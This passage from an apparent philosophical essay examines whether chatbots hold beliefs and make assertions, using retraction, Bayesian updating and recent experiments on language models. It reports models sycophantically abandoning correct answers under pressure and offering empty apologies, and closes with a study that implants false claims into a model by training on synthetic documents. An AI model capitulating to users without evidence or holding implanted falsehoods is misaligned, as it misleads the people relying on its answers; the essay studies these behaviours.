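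In one kind of situation, a speaker has good evidence for a claim but doesn't believe it, like a woman who has read the engineers' report on a glass walkway but can't believe it will hold her. If people may assert whatever their evidence supports, she can properly say, "The walkway is safe, but I don't believe it is." Lackey's creationist teacher follows a rule like this when she teaches evolution. If people may assert only what they believe, the woman should say the walkway isn't safe. In the speaker task, most models followed the belief rule and ruled out the paradoxical sentence, but in the listener task, many of the same models took that sentence to come from a speaker in this situation.

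Such mismatches were common. Of the situations in which a model ruled out the paradoxical sentence as a speaker, it still rated 2% to 34% as possible explanations of the sentence as a listener, depending on the model family. With written reasoning, this rose to 27% to 58%. Speaker and listener ratings matched in all 12 situations for only four of the 24 combinations of model and reasoning setting. Zheng and colleagues think the models have learned the paradox as a fact about sentences, both because of these mismatches and because the written reasoning often applied or reinterpreted a known rule about the paradox.

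Some of the mismatch might come from the scoring, which turns ratings into a verdict of possible or impossible. Suppose Robin would say the paradoxical sentence 2% of the time in the walkway case and 0.2% of the time in each of the other 11. If all 12 situations are equally likely beforehand, a listener who hears the sentence should give the walkway case a probability of 2 ÷ (2 + 11 × 0.2), or about 48%. A scorer who rounded the 2% down to "never" would count this sensible inference as a mistake. Zheng and colleagues calibrate each model's ratings before sorting them into possible and impossible, so the size of the effect depends on how good the calibration is.

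The experiment is better evidence about whether models understand assertion than about whether they make assertions. Even in the speaker task, a model only predicts what Robin would say. A linguist might have a mistaken theory of why Moore's sentence is absurd and still make assertions, as most people did before Moore pointed out the puzzle. An actor could explain the absurdity correctly while asserting nothing on stage. Evidence about a chatbot's assertions would have to come from how it treats its own answers. An interpreter could ask it for the capital of Spain and see whether it adds "but I don't believe that" without being asked to play a part. On the commitment account, she would also have to see how it responds when someone challenges the answer, including whether it withdraws a claim that turns out to be false.

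## Retraction as a criterion for belief and assertion

Suppose a chatbot tells a user that Barcelona is the capital of Spain. She pastes in the article of the Spanish constitution that makes Madrid the capital, and the chatbot outputs "You're right, I was wrong." We could read this as the chatbot changing its mind, or as it taking back a claim. How far the exchange supports either reading depends on what we require for a change of mind or a retraction besides the words.

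The weakest requirement is a *verbal test*, which the system passes if it says it was wrong when someone challenges it. An *evidence test* requires the system to admit error when, and only when, the evidence warrants it. A *follow-through test* also requires the change to carry through to the system's later answers and actions. The chatbot in the example passes the verbal test. To find out whether it passes the evidence test, the user would also have to challenge it when it was right. If it then books her a flight to Barcelona for a tour of the Spanish parliament, it fails the follow-through test.

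Retracting is a speech act, so the verbal test is relevant mainly to assertion. A witness who withdraws true testimony under threat passes this test without changing her mind. The evidence test is relevant to both belief and assertion, because evidence against a claim is a reason to stop believing it and to stop standing by it in front of others. The follow-through test mostly concerns belief, which shows in what someone does. It also has some relevance to assertion, since a speaker who takes a claim back and then repeats it to the next person hasn't really stopped standing by it.

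### Why beliefs should answer to evidence

If you think there is coffee in the pot and then see that the pot is empty, you stop thinking so. Helton (2020), in *If You Can't Change What You Believe, You Don't Believe It*, argues that the ability to do this is part of what belief is:

1. Someone who believes a claim and has strong enough evidence against it rationally ought to revise the belief.
2. If someone rationally ought to revise a state of mind, she can do so with the psychological mechanisms and skills she already has.
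3. So anyone who has a belief, and strong enough evidence against it, is able to revise it.

To support the second step, Helton points out that someone who can't read Mandarin has no rational duty to revise a belief in response to a Mandarin text. A state that its owner couldn't revise would be something other than a belief, such as a supposition or a pretence.

Flores, in *Why Think that Belief is Evidence-Responsive?*, reaches a similar conclusion by asking what we use the concept of belief for. One use is to pick out attitudes that we can change with evidence rather than pressure or bullying. If you hear that your neighbour believes the road is closed, you know it makes sense to show him the traffic report.

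Acceptance, by contrast, can vary with a speaker's purposes, so Friedman and Duede would test for it by changing the practical stakes. If a user adds that her job depends on the answer, she gives the chatbot a reason to check its answer or to hedge, but no evidence about Spain. If the chatbot then drops "Madrid", it probably accepted that answer only for the purposes of a casual chat.

In *Rational Animals*, Davidson argues that belief requires more than revision. He imagines believing that there is a coin in his pocket, emptying the pocket and finding none. To be surprised, he must not only lose the belief but also notice that it was false, and for that he needs the concept of a belief. Davidson holds that a creature that could never be surprised in this way would have no beliefs. The words "I was wrong" matter more on his view than on Helton's, because they express this contrast between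 what someone believed and what is true. He also thinks that only creatures with language can grasp the contrast, though he admits that he doesn't know how to prove it.

### Why speakers should withdraw claims

Ball's *Commitment and Obligation in Speech Act Theory* argues that assertions must create commitments because speakers can retract them. Retracting a claim ends something that began with the assertion and would otherwise have continued, which Ball identifies as the speaker's commitment to the truth of what she said. Krabbe's *The problem of retraction in critical discussion* (2001) says that someone who never retracts, even in the face of cogent arguments, is hardly a reasonable person to argue with, but that too many retractions disrupt a discussion. The evidence test requires roughly the same balance.

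The connection between retraction and assertion can't be used to prove that a chatbot makes assertions, because calling its words a retraction already assumes that it asserted something. An interpreter can still ask whether two of the chatbot's outputs make better sense as a claim and its withdrawal than as unrelated pieces of text. If the chatbot stops using the claim, corrects anything that relied on it and warns the user about the consequences, treating the outputs as a claim and its withdrawal explains a good deal of this behaviour. On the commitment account, however, this would not settle whether the chatbot ever owed the user anything.

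### MacFarlane's rule

The philosopher John MacFarlane has proposed a rule for when speakers must retract an assertion, which Zeman discusses at length in *Relativism and Retraction*. Put simply, someone who asserted p in one context, c₁, must retract it in a later context, c₂, if p, as used in c₁, is not true when assessed from c₂.

The rule mentions two contexts because MacFarlane thinks the truth of some claims depends on who is assessing them. In one of Zeman's examples, Bart used to love liquorice and called it tasty, but his tastes have changed. What he said is false by his present tastes, so the rule requires him to take it back. The change of context makes no difference to the truth of "Barcelona is the capital of Spain", so in that case the rule just requires speakers to withdraw a false claim.

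Many philosophers doubt that speakers have such a duty. Kai von Fintel and Anthony Gillies describe Alex, who says that Billy's keys might be in the drawer. Billy looks, finds nothing and complains. Alex refuses to take anything back because he only said that the keys might be there, and his refusal seems reasonable. Teresa Marques makes the same point about taste. An adult who no longer finds the children's programme *Pocoyo* funny needn't say that she was wrong to find it funny when she was three. Marques also argues, against MacFarlane's account of assertion, that speakers aren't obliged to commit themselves to retracting what they assert and admitting that it was incorrect.

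Experiments have produced mixed results. Joshua Knobe and Seth Yalcin described an expert who makes a statement, learns more and says "I was wrong," and asked people to rate from 1 to 7 whether the expert was right to say so. The average was between 6 and 7 when the original statement was plain, but only about 4 when it said that something "might" be so. In another experiment, people were more willing to agree that a speaker could appropriately take back a "might" claim than that the claim was false. Markus Kneer found little agreement that people whose tastes had changed were *required* to take back what they had said. Zeman replies that retracting can be appropriate without being compulsory, and that Kneer's participants may have judged the old claims by the old tastes. Zeman would restrict the rule to certain kinds of conversation.

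This dispute is mostly about taste and possibility, so it doesn't affect the case against Barcelona. But it affects how to test a chatbot. If a chatbot says a restaurant *might* be open, and stands by this after learning that the restaurant was closed, it has done nothing odd. Tests should use plain factual claims, for which Knobe and Yalcin's participants strongly endorsed saying "I was wrong". Even then, an interpreter shouldn't confuse MacFarlane's rule, which depends on what is true, with the evidence test, which depends on what the system has reason to think. For example, a user who shows a chatbot a convincing forgery of a constitution could give it good reason to withdraw a true claim.

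Diana Raffman discusses a case in which a speaker revises her view without retracting what she said. Sally says that Joe might be in China. When she learns that he has no visa yet, she says that in that case he certainly can't be, but doesn't mention her earlier remark. Zeman holds that neither silence nor asserting the opposite amounts to retraction, because the speaker has to address the earlier assertion directly, for example by saying "Scratch that." A chatbot that switches from "Barcelona" to "Madrid" without comment therefore fails the verbal test, although it may have fully revised its view.

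### How far a challenge should move a system

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on evidence, makes the evidence test more precise. Suppose a system is 80% confident that a museum opens on Mondays. It then reads a notice that is nine times likelier to exist if the museum is closed on Mondays than if it is open. Its new confidence should be

0.8 × 1 ÷ (0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 9) = 0.8 ÷ 2.6 ≈ 31%

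Suppose the user just asks "Are you sure?" instead of showing the system the notice. If she would be equally likely to ask this whether the answer was right or wrong, her question is no evidence either way. The 9 in the formula becomes a 1, and the system should stay at 80%.

| | After the notice | After "Are you sure?" |
|---|---|---|
| A system that follows the evidence | 31% | 80% |
| A stubborn system | 80% | 80% |
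| A compliant system | 31% | 31% |

The compliant system revises its answers, but it doesn't follow evidence. Someone who only ever showed it good evidence against its answers could not tell it apart from the system that follows evidence.

In practice, "Are you sure?" is often weak evidence that the answer is wrong. If users ask it after 30% of wrong answers and 20% of right ones, they are 1.5 times as likely to ask after a wrong answer, and the system's confidence should drop from 80% to about 73%. A drop to 31% would make sense only if users were nine times as likely to ask after a wrong answer. The system also should not lower its confidence by the same amount each time a user repeats the question, because her second "Are you sure?" mostly reflects the same doubt as her first.

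The right response also depends on how confident the system was initially. If it was 99% confident about the museum, the same notice should lower its confidence only to about 92%, and it should stand by its answer, perhaps with a warning. So an interpreter who sees a chatbot decline to retract needs some idea of how confident it was before she can conclude that it ignores evidence.

Ball makes a similar point about assertion with an example. Someone says that there is a goldfinch in the yard. When challenged, she says that she can see it. If the challenger persists, she may have nothing to add, but she needn't take the claim back. Ball uses this against Robert Brandom's view that speakers must be able to back up any challenged assertion with further assertions. If Ball is right, a speaker can run out of reasons without having a reason to retract, and a chatbot doesn't fail in any duty by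 holding firm against a bare challenge.

### People who can't be corrected

Murray Shanahan thinks that something can have beliefs about the world we share only if it can update its beliefs appropriately on evidence from that world. In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever consider this as an objection to their view that ChatGPT has beliefs. They answer that many people are dogmatic and biased, and don't update appropriately, yet nobody denies that these people have beliefs.

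But Shanahan's condition concerns an ability, and dogmatists may have abilities they don't use. Someone who refuses to read the election results could still change his mind if he read them. Helton's view can count him as a believer, because it requires that people be able to revise their beliefs, not that they be inclined to.

Helton's own example is a harder case. Sheryl learns that her local farmers' market is on Fridays. She then suffers a small brain injury whose only effect is that she can't revise this one view. The market moves to Sundays. She sees the flyers, her friends tell her repeatedly, and she comes across the Sunday market by accident, but she still turns up to shop every Friday. Helton concludes that she doesn't believe the market is on Fridays.

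An interpretationist will find this hard to accept, since nothing explains the shopping bags as well as the belief that the market is on Fridays. Helton replies that a state can guide action, support inferences and attract sincere endorsement without being a belief, and cites a novel in which a teenager copes with her uncle's abuse through an elaborate fantasy that he is a vampire. But the teenager also believes the truth about her uncle, which explains the fantasy, whereas Sheryl has no such underlying belief. If she doesn't believe that the market is on Fridays, she seems to have no view about market day, which is strange to say of someone who plans her week around it.

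Delusions raise the same problem in real life. *Delusional Evidence-Responsiveness* (Flores, 2021) mentions a patient who was sure that an acquaintance loved her, even after he told her on the phone that he didn't love her and barely remembered her. Some philosophers conclude that delusions aren't beliefs, and others that beliefs needn't respond to evidence. Flores rejects the assumption behind both conclusions, that people with delusions can't respond to evidence about them. Strange experiences, strong motives and cognitive biases can mask a person's capacity to respond to evidence without destroying it, just as a runner can be capable of finishing ten kilometres in under forty minutes but fail to when she is injured.

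Flores's account could also apply to a chatbot that abandons correct answers whenever a user disapproves of them, since training to please users might be masking a capacity to follow evidence. But anyone could explain any failure this way, so the claim needs independent support. Researchers could present the same evidence in a document, with no sign of what the user wants to hear, and see whether the chatbot then responds to its strength. If it didn't, they would have no reason to posit a hidden capacity.

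For an interpretationist, the ability to revise is more plausibly a requirement on a whole system than on each belief. Helton notes that the views of Davidson and Dennett imply that believers have some disposition to revise. Sheryl meets this condition because she revises everything except her view about the market. A system that never changed any answer, whatever anyone showed it, would be much harder to interpret as having beliefs.

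### A bag of marbles

Cappelen and Dever's second answer to Shanahan is that ChatGPT does update. They told it that a bag held 999 large red marbles and one small blue one, and that they had drawn a marble at random. It put its confidence that the marble was red at 99.9%. When they added that the marble was small, it lowered this to 0%. They asked what colour the marble was, and it said "highly likely" blue. Cappelen and Dever note that this was slightly too cautious, since the only small marble in the bag was blue.

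ChatGPT's confidence changed in the right direction and by the right amount, which is some evidence that it passes the evidence test. But a student can solve the same problem in an exam without believing that any bag exists, so the exchange may show only that ChatGPT could reason about a supposition. It would also have been useful to add an irrelevant detail, such as that the marble was bought in Toledo, and check that the confidence stayed at 99.9%.

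Another objection is that the model only receives more text, while real evidence comes from the world. Cappelen and Dever answer that being told something is a way of encountering a new fact. A critic might add that people can check what they hear by going to look, while a system that receives only text can't. Cappelen and Dever think this matters less than it seems, because someone who doubts one report can ask for another. Further reports can make the system more accurate, but only if it treats some as more reliable than others instead of believing whichever came last.

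### Thermostats, databases and scripts

Some systems that clearly have no beliefs do part of what the tests require.

| | Says it was wrong | Responds to evidence | Carries the change through |
|---|---|---|---|
| A thermostat | No | Yes, about temperature | Yes, it switches the boiler |
| A database | No | No, it stores any authorised entry | Yes, wherever it uses the entry |
| A scripted apology | Yes | No | No |

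If a clerk changes the capital of Spain to Toledo in a company's database, every address label and travel form that draws on that entry changes too. Few people revise their opinions so consistently, but the database would also accept "Atlantis" as the capital. By contrast, when a script answers every complaint with "I was wrong, thank you for correcting me", nothing else changes.

An engineer could combine these abilities in a heating system. Whenever a new sensor reading replaced a faulty one, the system might display "I was wrong, it is warmer than I thought" and then adjust the boiler. It would pass all three tests on the subject of room temperature, but it seems absurd to say that it believes or asserts anything.

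Davidson would say that the heating system has no grasp of the difference between what it takes the temperature to be and what the temperature is. He points out that animals can learn to change their behaviour in useful ways without grasping this difference. An interpretationist who finds his requirement too strong can say instead that, as with the robot vacuum, a few simple rules predict everything the system does. Either way, passing the tests on one subject isn't enough. The tests become informative when a system passes them on many subjects, with kinds of evidence nobody planned for, and when a single correction affects answers that no engineer had linked to it.

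### What people take back about chatbots

Cappelen and Dever also use retraction in a different argument, that people speak literally when they say that ChatGPT answered a question. Someone who says that her refrigerator is angry with her will readily back down if a friend asks whether refrigerators can be angry, but someone who says that ChatGPT told her how to get from Heathrow to central London will typically stand by it, and add that the directions were very detailed. They conclude that the second speaker wasn't speaking loosely. They make a similar point against Mallory's view that users are only pretending, since people who say that Claude answered them don't admit to pretending when asked.

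In this argument, human speakers retract, or refuse to retract, their own descriptions of a chatbot. The argument therefore doesn't show whether chatbots withdraw their claims, and it supports a conclusion only about what people think. Before Copernicus, someone who said that the sun had moved behind the hill would have stood by that too. Cappelen and Dever accept that this pattern of retraction isn't decisive, but they regard people's ordinary judgments about chatbots as good initial evidence of what chatbots do.

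### Empty apologies

Chatbots often combine "I was wrong" with "I'm sorry". *Chatbot apologies* (Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz 2025) gives the example of a user who opened a conversation with Microsoft's Copilot by complaining that a wrong answer "the other day" had cost them $130. Copilot replied that it was really sorry and asked what the topic had been, so it apologised for an answer without knowing what the answer was.

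Magnus and colleagues argue that such apologies are empty, like a bank's recorded apology for a delay. They doubt that chatbots have beliefs or intentions, but their case doesn't rest on this alone. Apologising is an act, not just a report, and it requires the right social standing. It also requires first-person attitudes, which a system doesn't acquire by repeating other people's uses of "I". It presupposes that both sides recognise each other as moral agents, and that the one apologising can decide to behave differently. Finally, chatbots tend to apologise whenever a user complains, even if the complaint is baseless. A person who did this might be polite but wouldn't be apologising sincerely.

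Much of this doesn't apply to retraction. A teacher who taught her class something that later research overturned can take it back without feeling remorse or needing her pupils' forgiveness, because she did nothing wrong. The point about standing does apply if asserting requires a commitment to someone, since retracting is a way of ending that commitment. The point about first-person attitudes applies in a weaker form. To retract a claim, a speaker has to treat it as her own, but a chatbot's input marks which lines of the conversation were its output, and using that information seems much less demanding than feeling regret.

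Egan (2023), in *Norms and Effects for Assertion and Retraction*, asks whether retraction is a speech act in its own right or something we always do by performing another act, such as apologising or asserting the opposite. If a particular retraction consisted in an apology, Magnus and colleagues' argument would apply to it directly. If it consisted in asserting that the earlier claim was false, any system that could assert could also retract. If retraction is a separate act, as Zeman's distinctions suggest, the argument about apologies does not apply to retraction until someone shows that the two acts require the same abilities.

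The complaint about indiscriminate apologies applies fully to retractions. If a chatbot withdraws true claims as readily as false ones, a withdrawal gives the user no reason to doubt the claim. Magnus and colleagues accept, for the sake of argument, that pretending a chatbot makes assertions can be useful because it directs our attention to facts about the world, but they think that pretending it apologises only adds to a fantasy about the chatbot. Retraction resembles assertion in this respect, since "Ignore what I said about the 11:15, it doesn't run on Sundays" directs our attention to a fact about trains. Magnus and colleagues allow that even apologies could be informative if a chatbot apologised more for graver mistakes and refused to apologise when it had made none.

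### When the next conversation starts unchanged

Suppose the chatbot passes every test within one conversation. It retracts "Barcelona" when shown the constitution, stands by "Madrid" when the user asks whether it is sure, and books the right flight. The next day, another user asks what the capital of Spain is, and it answers "Barcelona".

If each conversation is a separate speaker, the first speaker's revision was complete, and a different speaker has now made the same mistake. If the speaker is the model, it has gone back to its old view overnight, but it may still have changed its mind the day before. A woman with severe amnesia might learn that her sister has moved, send a letter to the new address that afternoon, and forget the move by morning. We would say that she changed her mind and then forgot what she had learned. Helton counts reducing the strength of a belief as revising it,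 so a reduction that lasts only an hour should count too.

The case is different for assertion, because on Ball's account a commitment lasts until the speaker retracts it. Someone who takes back a claim in one conversation and makes it again in the next has a new commitment to answer for. If the model is the speaker, it keeps making commitments it has already withdrawn, and a user would be right to put little trust in its retractions. The same would be true of an airline whose website kept giving the wrong baggage fee while its staff corrected it for each passenger who complained.

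An unchanged answer isn't always a failure to follow evidence, however. If a user says that her office has moved to Toledo, a new conversation with somebody else doesn't contain that evidence, so it would be odd for the chatbot's answer there to depend on it. It is also safer if one user's claims don't automatically become the chatbot's view in millions of other conversations. Errors that a system could have found without help are better evidence of such a failure. Suppose a chatbot adds 3,477 and 2,508, gets 5,975, accepts the correction to 5,985 and makes the same mistake in every new conversation. Missing testimony doesn't explain the mistake, and correction changes the chatbot's answers within a conversation without changing whatever produces it.

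Magnus and colleagues think chatbots can't make serious apologies, partly because they don't remember earlier conversations. They add that even if a chatbot does better later, that doesn't show its apology expressed a change of heart. This seems right when the improvement comes from retraining unrelated to the conversation, but it is less convincing when the correction itself causes the improvement. For example, a coding agent might write in a project file that a certain test is unreliable, then read the note in the next day's session and stop relying on that test. A researcher could find out whether the agent is following evidence or only acting on what its notes say, as a database would, by planting a false note and seeing whether the agent drops it once the test keeps giving correct results.

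## How language models revise their answers in experiments

Researchers have run many experiments in which they ask a chatbot "Are you sure?" after it answers. *Room to Reconsider* (Lee, 2026) describes two early ones from 2023. Philippe Laban's group found that models frequently dropped correct answers when challenged, and that the wording of the challenge mattered. Mrinank Sharma's group found similar behaviour in several chatbots and related it to training on people's preferences. Sycophancy is the term researchers use for a model's tendency to side with its user. Capitulation is one form of sycophancy, in which the model gives up an answer because someone objects, although nobody has offered evidence against it.

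Around the same time, Gregor Betz and Kyle Richardson asked whether much smaller models could revise degrees of belief rationally. They trained models on artificial texts and found that further training on the models' own output made the models' probabilities more coherent and helped new evidence affect the probabilities of related claims. This was an early sign that such revision was possible, but it is only weak evidence of how today's chatbots behave.

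### Bare challenges

The early experiments mostly counted the correct answers that models abandoned, while Lee also counted the wrong answers that they corrected. Lee gave exam questions with four options to four models that had between 1.7 billion and 8 billion weights and were open, meaning that anyone can download the weights. Each model first had to answer without reasoning. Lee then objected, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", and let the model write a reply before giving its final answer. Lee limited some replies to 96 tokens and others to 1,024.

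| Model and questions | Reply limit (tokens) | Right answers dropped | Wrong answers corrected | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, mixed subjects | 96 | 8.4% | 12.3% | −1.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, mixed subjects | 1,024 | 13.6% | 43.2% | +5.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, mixed subjects | 96 | 13.0% | 21.8% | −2.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, mixed subjects | 1,024 | 12.6% | 43.1% | +3.8 |
| OLMo-2-7B, mixed subjects | 1,024 | 19.7% | 33.7% | +2.2 |
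| OLMo-2-7B, science | 1,024 | 12.8% | 36.8% | −1.2 |

The changes for OLMo-2 are small enough to be due to chance, but the gains for the two Qwen models with long replies are not. When it could reason at length, Qwen3-4B was about three times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to abandon a right one.

A language model that changes its answer after a challenge that gives no reasons isn't always capitulating. By Bayes' rule, such a challenge is little or no evidence, but the rule describes a reasoner who has already drawn every conclusion from what she knows. A model that answered without reasoning hasn't done that. The challenge can prompt it to work the problem out, and it may then find a good reason to change its answer.

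Whether challenges help overall also depends on how often the model was right to begin with. If it was right on a share *a* of the questions, drops a share *k* of its right answers and corrects a share *c* of its wrong ones, its accuracy changes by

(1 − a)c − ak

For Qwen3-4B with long replies, the net gain in accuracy from challenges is 0.34 × 0.432 − 0.66 × 0.136, or about 5.7 points. A model that is nearly always right has few errors to correct, so challenges can lower its accuracy even if it rarely capitulates.

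Some of the dropped answers are hard to explain as guesses that the model reconsidered. Even with long replies, Qwen3-4B abandoned 11.3% of the right answers it had given a probability of at least 90%. The verbal test can reveal little. For example, OLMo-2 opened about 80% of its replies with a concession such as "You're right", but on the mixed questions it changed fewer than a fifth of its right answers.

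Language models change their answers more often when a user challenges them more strongly. In *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), "Are you sure?" changed between 4% and 11% of answers, depending on the model, and a user's false claim changed between 15% and 34%. Even o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025, gave in to false claims in 18% of trials. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) compares eleven wordings of a challenge and reports that models agreed more with the more aggressive ones. Some of the eleven mention an expert or a textbook, which gives a model some reason to reconsider. A model that follows evidence shouldn't be swayed by the extra force of "Correct yourself immediately", which offers no such reason.

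### Good evidence against wrong answers

To pass the evidence test, a system also has to change its answer when someone shows it good evidence against it. A simple measure of both requirements is the retraction rate after good counter-evidence minus the rate after a bare challenge. Suppose two chatbots each retract 90% of their claims when shown good counter-evidence. If one retracts 60% after a bare challenge and the other 5%, they score 30 and 85 points respectively.

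In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) measured how four small open models revise their answers. When a model answered wrongly, they gave it a reference note. For instance, one model attributed a violin concerto to Tchaikovsky, then changed its answer to Bruch after seeing a note about Max Bruch's concerto. When a model answered correctly, a user suggested a wrong answer and asked whether it was sure. The table gives averages over four sets of questions.

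| Model | Wrong answers corrected after evidence | Right answers dropped after a challenge | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 53.7% | 17.1% | 36.6 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 59.8% | 49.9% | 9.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 64.1% | 73.6% | −9.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 60.7% | 70.5% | −9.8 |

The two Llama models gave up right answers under pressure more often than they corrected wrong ones with evidence. The comparison isn't quite fair to them, because the two rates come from different questions, and those a model gets wrong are probably harder. The challenge also named an alternative answer, so it wasn't entirely bare. The averages also hide wide variation between types of question. For Qwen3-8B, the difference was 63 points on mathematical problems but −15 on questions that invite popular misconceptions. A better experiment would send both messages about the same claims and define retraction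 carefully, since *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) warns that confusing answers a model flips with answers it merely abandons can reverse a comparison.

The difference measure also shows when training a model not to capitulate has made it less likely to correct its mistakes. Ma and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B to keep correct answers under pressure. On fact-checking questions, the share of right answers it dropped then fell by 33 percentage points, but the share of wrong answers it corrected when shown evidence fell by 54. Its score on the difference measure therefore worsened by about 21 points.

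Lee's results suggest that giving in to pressure and correcting mistakes are easier to separate when a model can reason at length. Lee trained a probe on the model's activations to predict which wrong answers it would correct. When replies were cut short, the same probe helped predict which right answers the model would drop, possibly because both depended on a general tendency to change answers. With long replies, the probe did not improve on predictions based on the model's confidence alone.

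Evidence can also count against a claim by removing a reason for it. In *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?*, Park, Lim and Choi (2026) told ten open models to choose the candidate with priority or, if nobody had priority, the one with the highest score. When told that candidate B had priority, all the models chose B. The researchers then withdrew that statement. In half of the cases another candidate had the highest score, and the models switched correctly 93.1% of the time. In the other half B had the highest score, so B was still the right choice, but the models stuck with B only 46.7% of the time.

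The models seem to have treated the loss of one reason for a conclusion as grounds for dropping the conclusion. They would have looked excellent in an experiment that included only cases where the answer should change. Writing a short explanation before answering raised accuracy from 46.7% to 74.5%. Instructions to review the remaining evidence helped much less, by about 3 points on average across four tasks. The gap was similar on a set of logic problems, with 81.3% correct when the answer should change and 30.9% when it should stay the same. On a task about keeping track of a changing situation, the gap was smaller and reversed, with higher accuracy when the answer should stay the same.

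Sadhu, Shahad and Marino (2026), in *DERELAB*, found nearly the opposite fault. They tested nine models, including proprietary ones, in conversations where new information strengthened or weakened an earlier conclusion. Nearly all accepted information that fitted the conclusion and resisted information that didn't. Several correctly identified an update as weakening the conclusion but still didn't revise it. Models seem to give up too much when told directly to withdraw a premise, but they can fail to revise a conclusion when a fact undermines it less directly.

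### Mistakes that models withdraw unasked

If a model corrects itself before anyone objects, it can't be yielding to a challenge. Yang and Jia (2025), in *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, studied such cases with requests like "Name a politician who was born in New York City". They took a wrong answer that the model had produced, such as Hillary Clinton, and let the model continue writing from there. They used only answers that the model could recognise as wrong. For example, when they asked it separately where Clinton was born, it named somewhere other than New York City.

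The models rarely withdrew these answers. Llama-3.1-8B withdrew 26% of them, and 15% in a second set of questions about celebrities' children. Two other models withdrew between 1.5% and 13%. The answers that the models withdrew were usually wrong.

Yang and Jia then trained a probe to tell true answers from false ones, using general-knowledge questions unrelated to retraction. They applied the probe to a model's activations just after the model had named someone. It predicted well whether the model would withdraw the answer, but poorly whether the answer was correct. The models withdrew more than 70% of their answers, including correct ones, when Yang and Jia shifted the activations towards the probe's "false" side, and almost none when they shifted them the other way.

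This is some of the best evidence that a retraction can express something like a change in belief. Yang and Jia identified the internal state without looking at retractions, and altering it altered what the models took back. But the state works partly by a less interesting route. Llama-3.1-8B stopped writing straight after the name in 74% of the politician-style cases, which left it no chance to retract anything. When Yang and Jia simply added the word "is" after the name, so that the model had to go on, it withdrew 57% of its wrong answers instead of 26%. (On the celebrity questions, the extra word made no difference.)

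The results also make it harder to say what the model believed. It could say where Clinton was born, but just after it wrongly named her, its internal state was like its state after a true answer. An interpreter might compare it to a person who blurts out "Sydney" when asked for the capital of Australia, although she knows that it is Canberra. If the model is like her, its failure to retract a mistake doesn't show that it lacks the belief that would correct it. Yang and Jia deliberately left out reasoning models, which often interrupt themselves with remarks like "Wait, no", so the low retraction rates they found don't apply to those models.

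### Comparisons with Bayes' rule

A system can revise its view in the right direction but by too much. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, asked models which of two latitudes was correct for a city. They then told each model that another model, with a stated accuracy, had chosen the same latitude or the other one. Because this adviser was fictitious, they could set its accuracy at any level and calculate how much its advice should matter.

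Suppose a model is 80% confident, and an adviser that is right 70% of the time disagrees. Its confidence should fall to

0.8 × 0.3 ÷ (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) ≈ 63%

so it should keep its answer. Google's Gemma 3 12B lowered its confidence by about 2.6 times the correct amount on average. In this example, that would take it down to about 37% and make it switch. When the adviser agreed, its confidence rose by roughly the right amount. Gemma did respond to the strength of the evidence, since it switched more often when the adviser was more accurate.

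Those figures come from trials in which the researchers hid the model's earlier answer from it. Opposing advice changed its answer 85% of the time in these trials, compared with 39% when the answer was visible. Seeing its own answer also made the model more confident when the adviser offered no opinion, although it had learned nothing new about the city. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, also overreacted to disagreement and favored its own answer when that answer was visible.

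By contrast, *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2025) found that models changed their probabilities too little in response to evidence. It tested base models with up to 14 billion weights. A typical item measured how much the sentence "I prefer reading social observers" raised a model's probability that the writer's favourite author was Jane Austen rather than Shakespeare, and compared this with the change that Bayes' theorem implied given the model's other probabilities. Larger models followed the theorem more closely, but even their probabilities changed less than half as much as they should have. The experiment involved no disagreement and the models had no chat training, and either difference could explain the contrast with Gemma.

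A model's current answer also doesn't show how much evidence would change it. A person who has seen one head in two tosses of a coin and one who has seen 20 heads in 40 both expect heads half the time, but the next few tosses should change the first person's estimate much more. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, used this difference to measure how firmly nine open models held their estimates. They gave a model either a written record of 64 tosses or a summary of the number of heads and tails, and then showed it 16 new tosses. The record and the summary contain the same evidence about the coin, so in either case the model should treat its estimate as based on 64 tosses.

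The models treated the record as 20 to 53 observations, depending on the model, and the summary as 9 to 151. Suppose the first 64 tosses were half heads and 12 of the 16 new ones are heads. An ideal observer would put the chance of heads at about 55%. An observer who treated the old evidence as 20 tosses would say 61%, and one who treated it as 151 would say 52%. The largest model, with 397 billion parameters, was no closer to the correct weight than the smallest. But when the models first wrote out the counts in their reasoning, they treated the old evidence as 58 to 67 observations in either form.

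Li and colleagues conclude that these models retain an answer but not the evidence for it, and must infer from the text each time how firmly to hold it. A person who has forgotten why she believes something can also misjudge how firmly to believe it. An interpreter can still attribute estimates of the coin's bias to the models, but to predict how they will revise those estimates, she needs to know how they received the evidence.

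Among the more recent commercial models in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026), Claude Opus 5 revised its estimates the least. After 16 pieces of evidence about a scientific hypothesis, it had raised the odds of the correct verdict by a factor of about 1.4 on average, compared with 2.7 for a version of Qwen3. The smaller change isn't necessarily a fault, because a model already trained on related findings would have less to learn from new ones. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) reports that early in a game, models' internal estimates of an opponent's strategy, which researchers read from their activations, followed Bayes' rule more closely than their stated estimates. It also reports that updating became worse over long interactions.

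### Facts implanted by training

Most of these experiments left the models' weights unchanged, so nothing a model accepted in one conversation would carry over to the next. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, changed the weights to implant particular claims. They trained Meta's Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 model-written documents that all took the same false claim for granted, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages. They repeated this with other false claims. One such claim was that people usually bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F.

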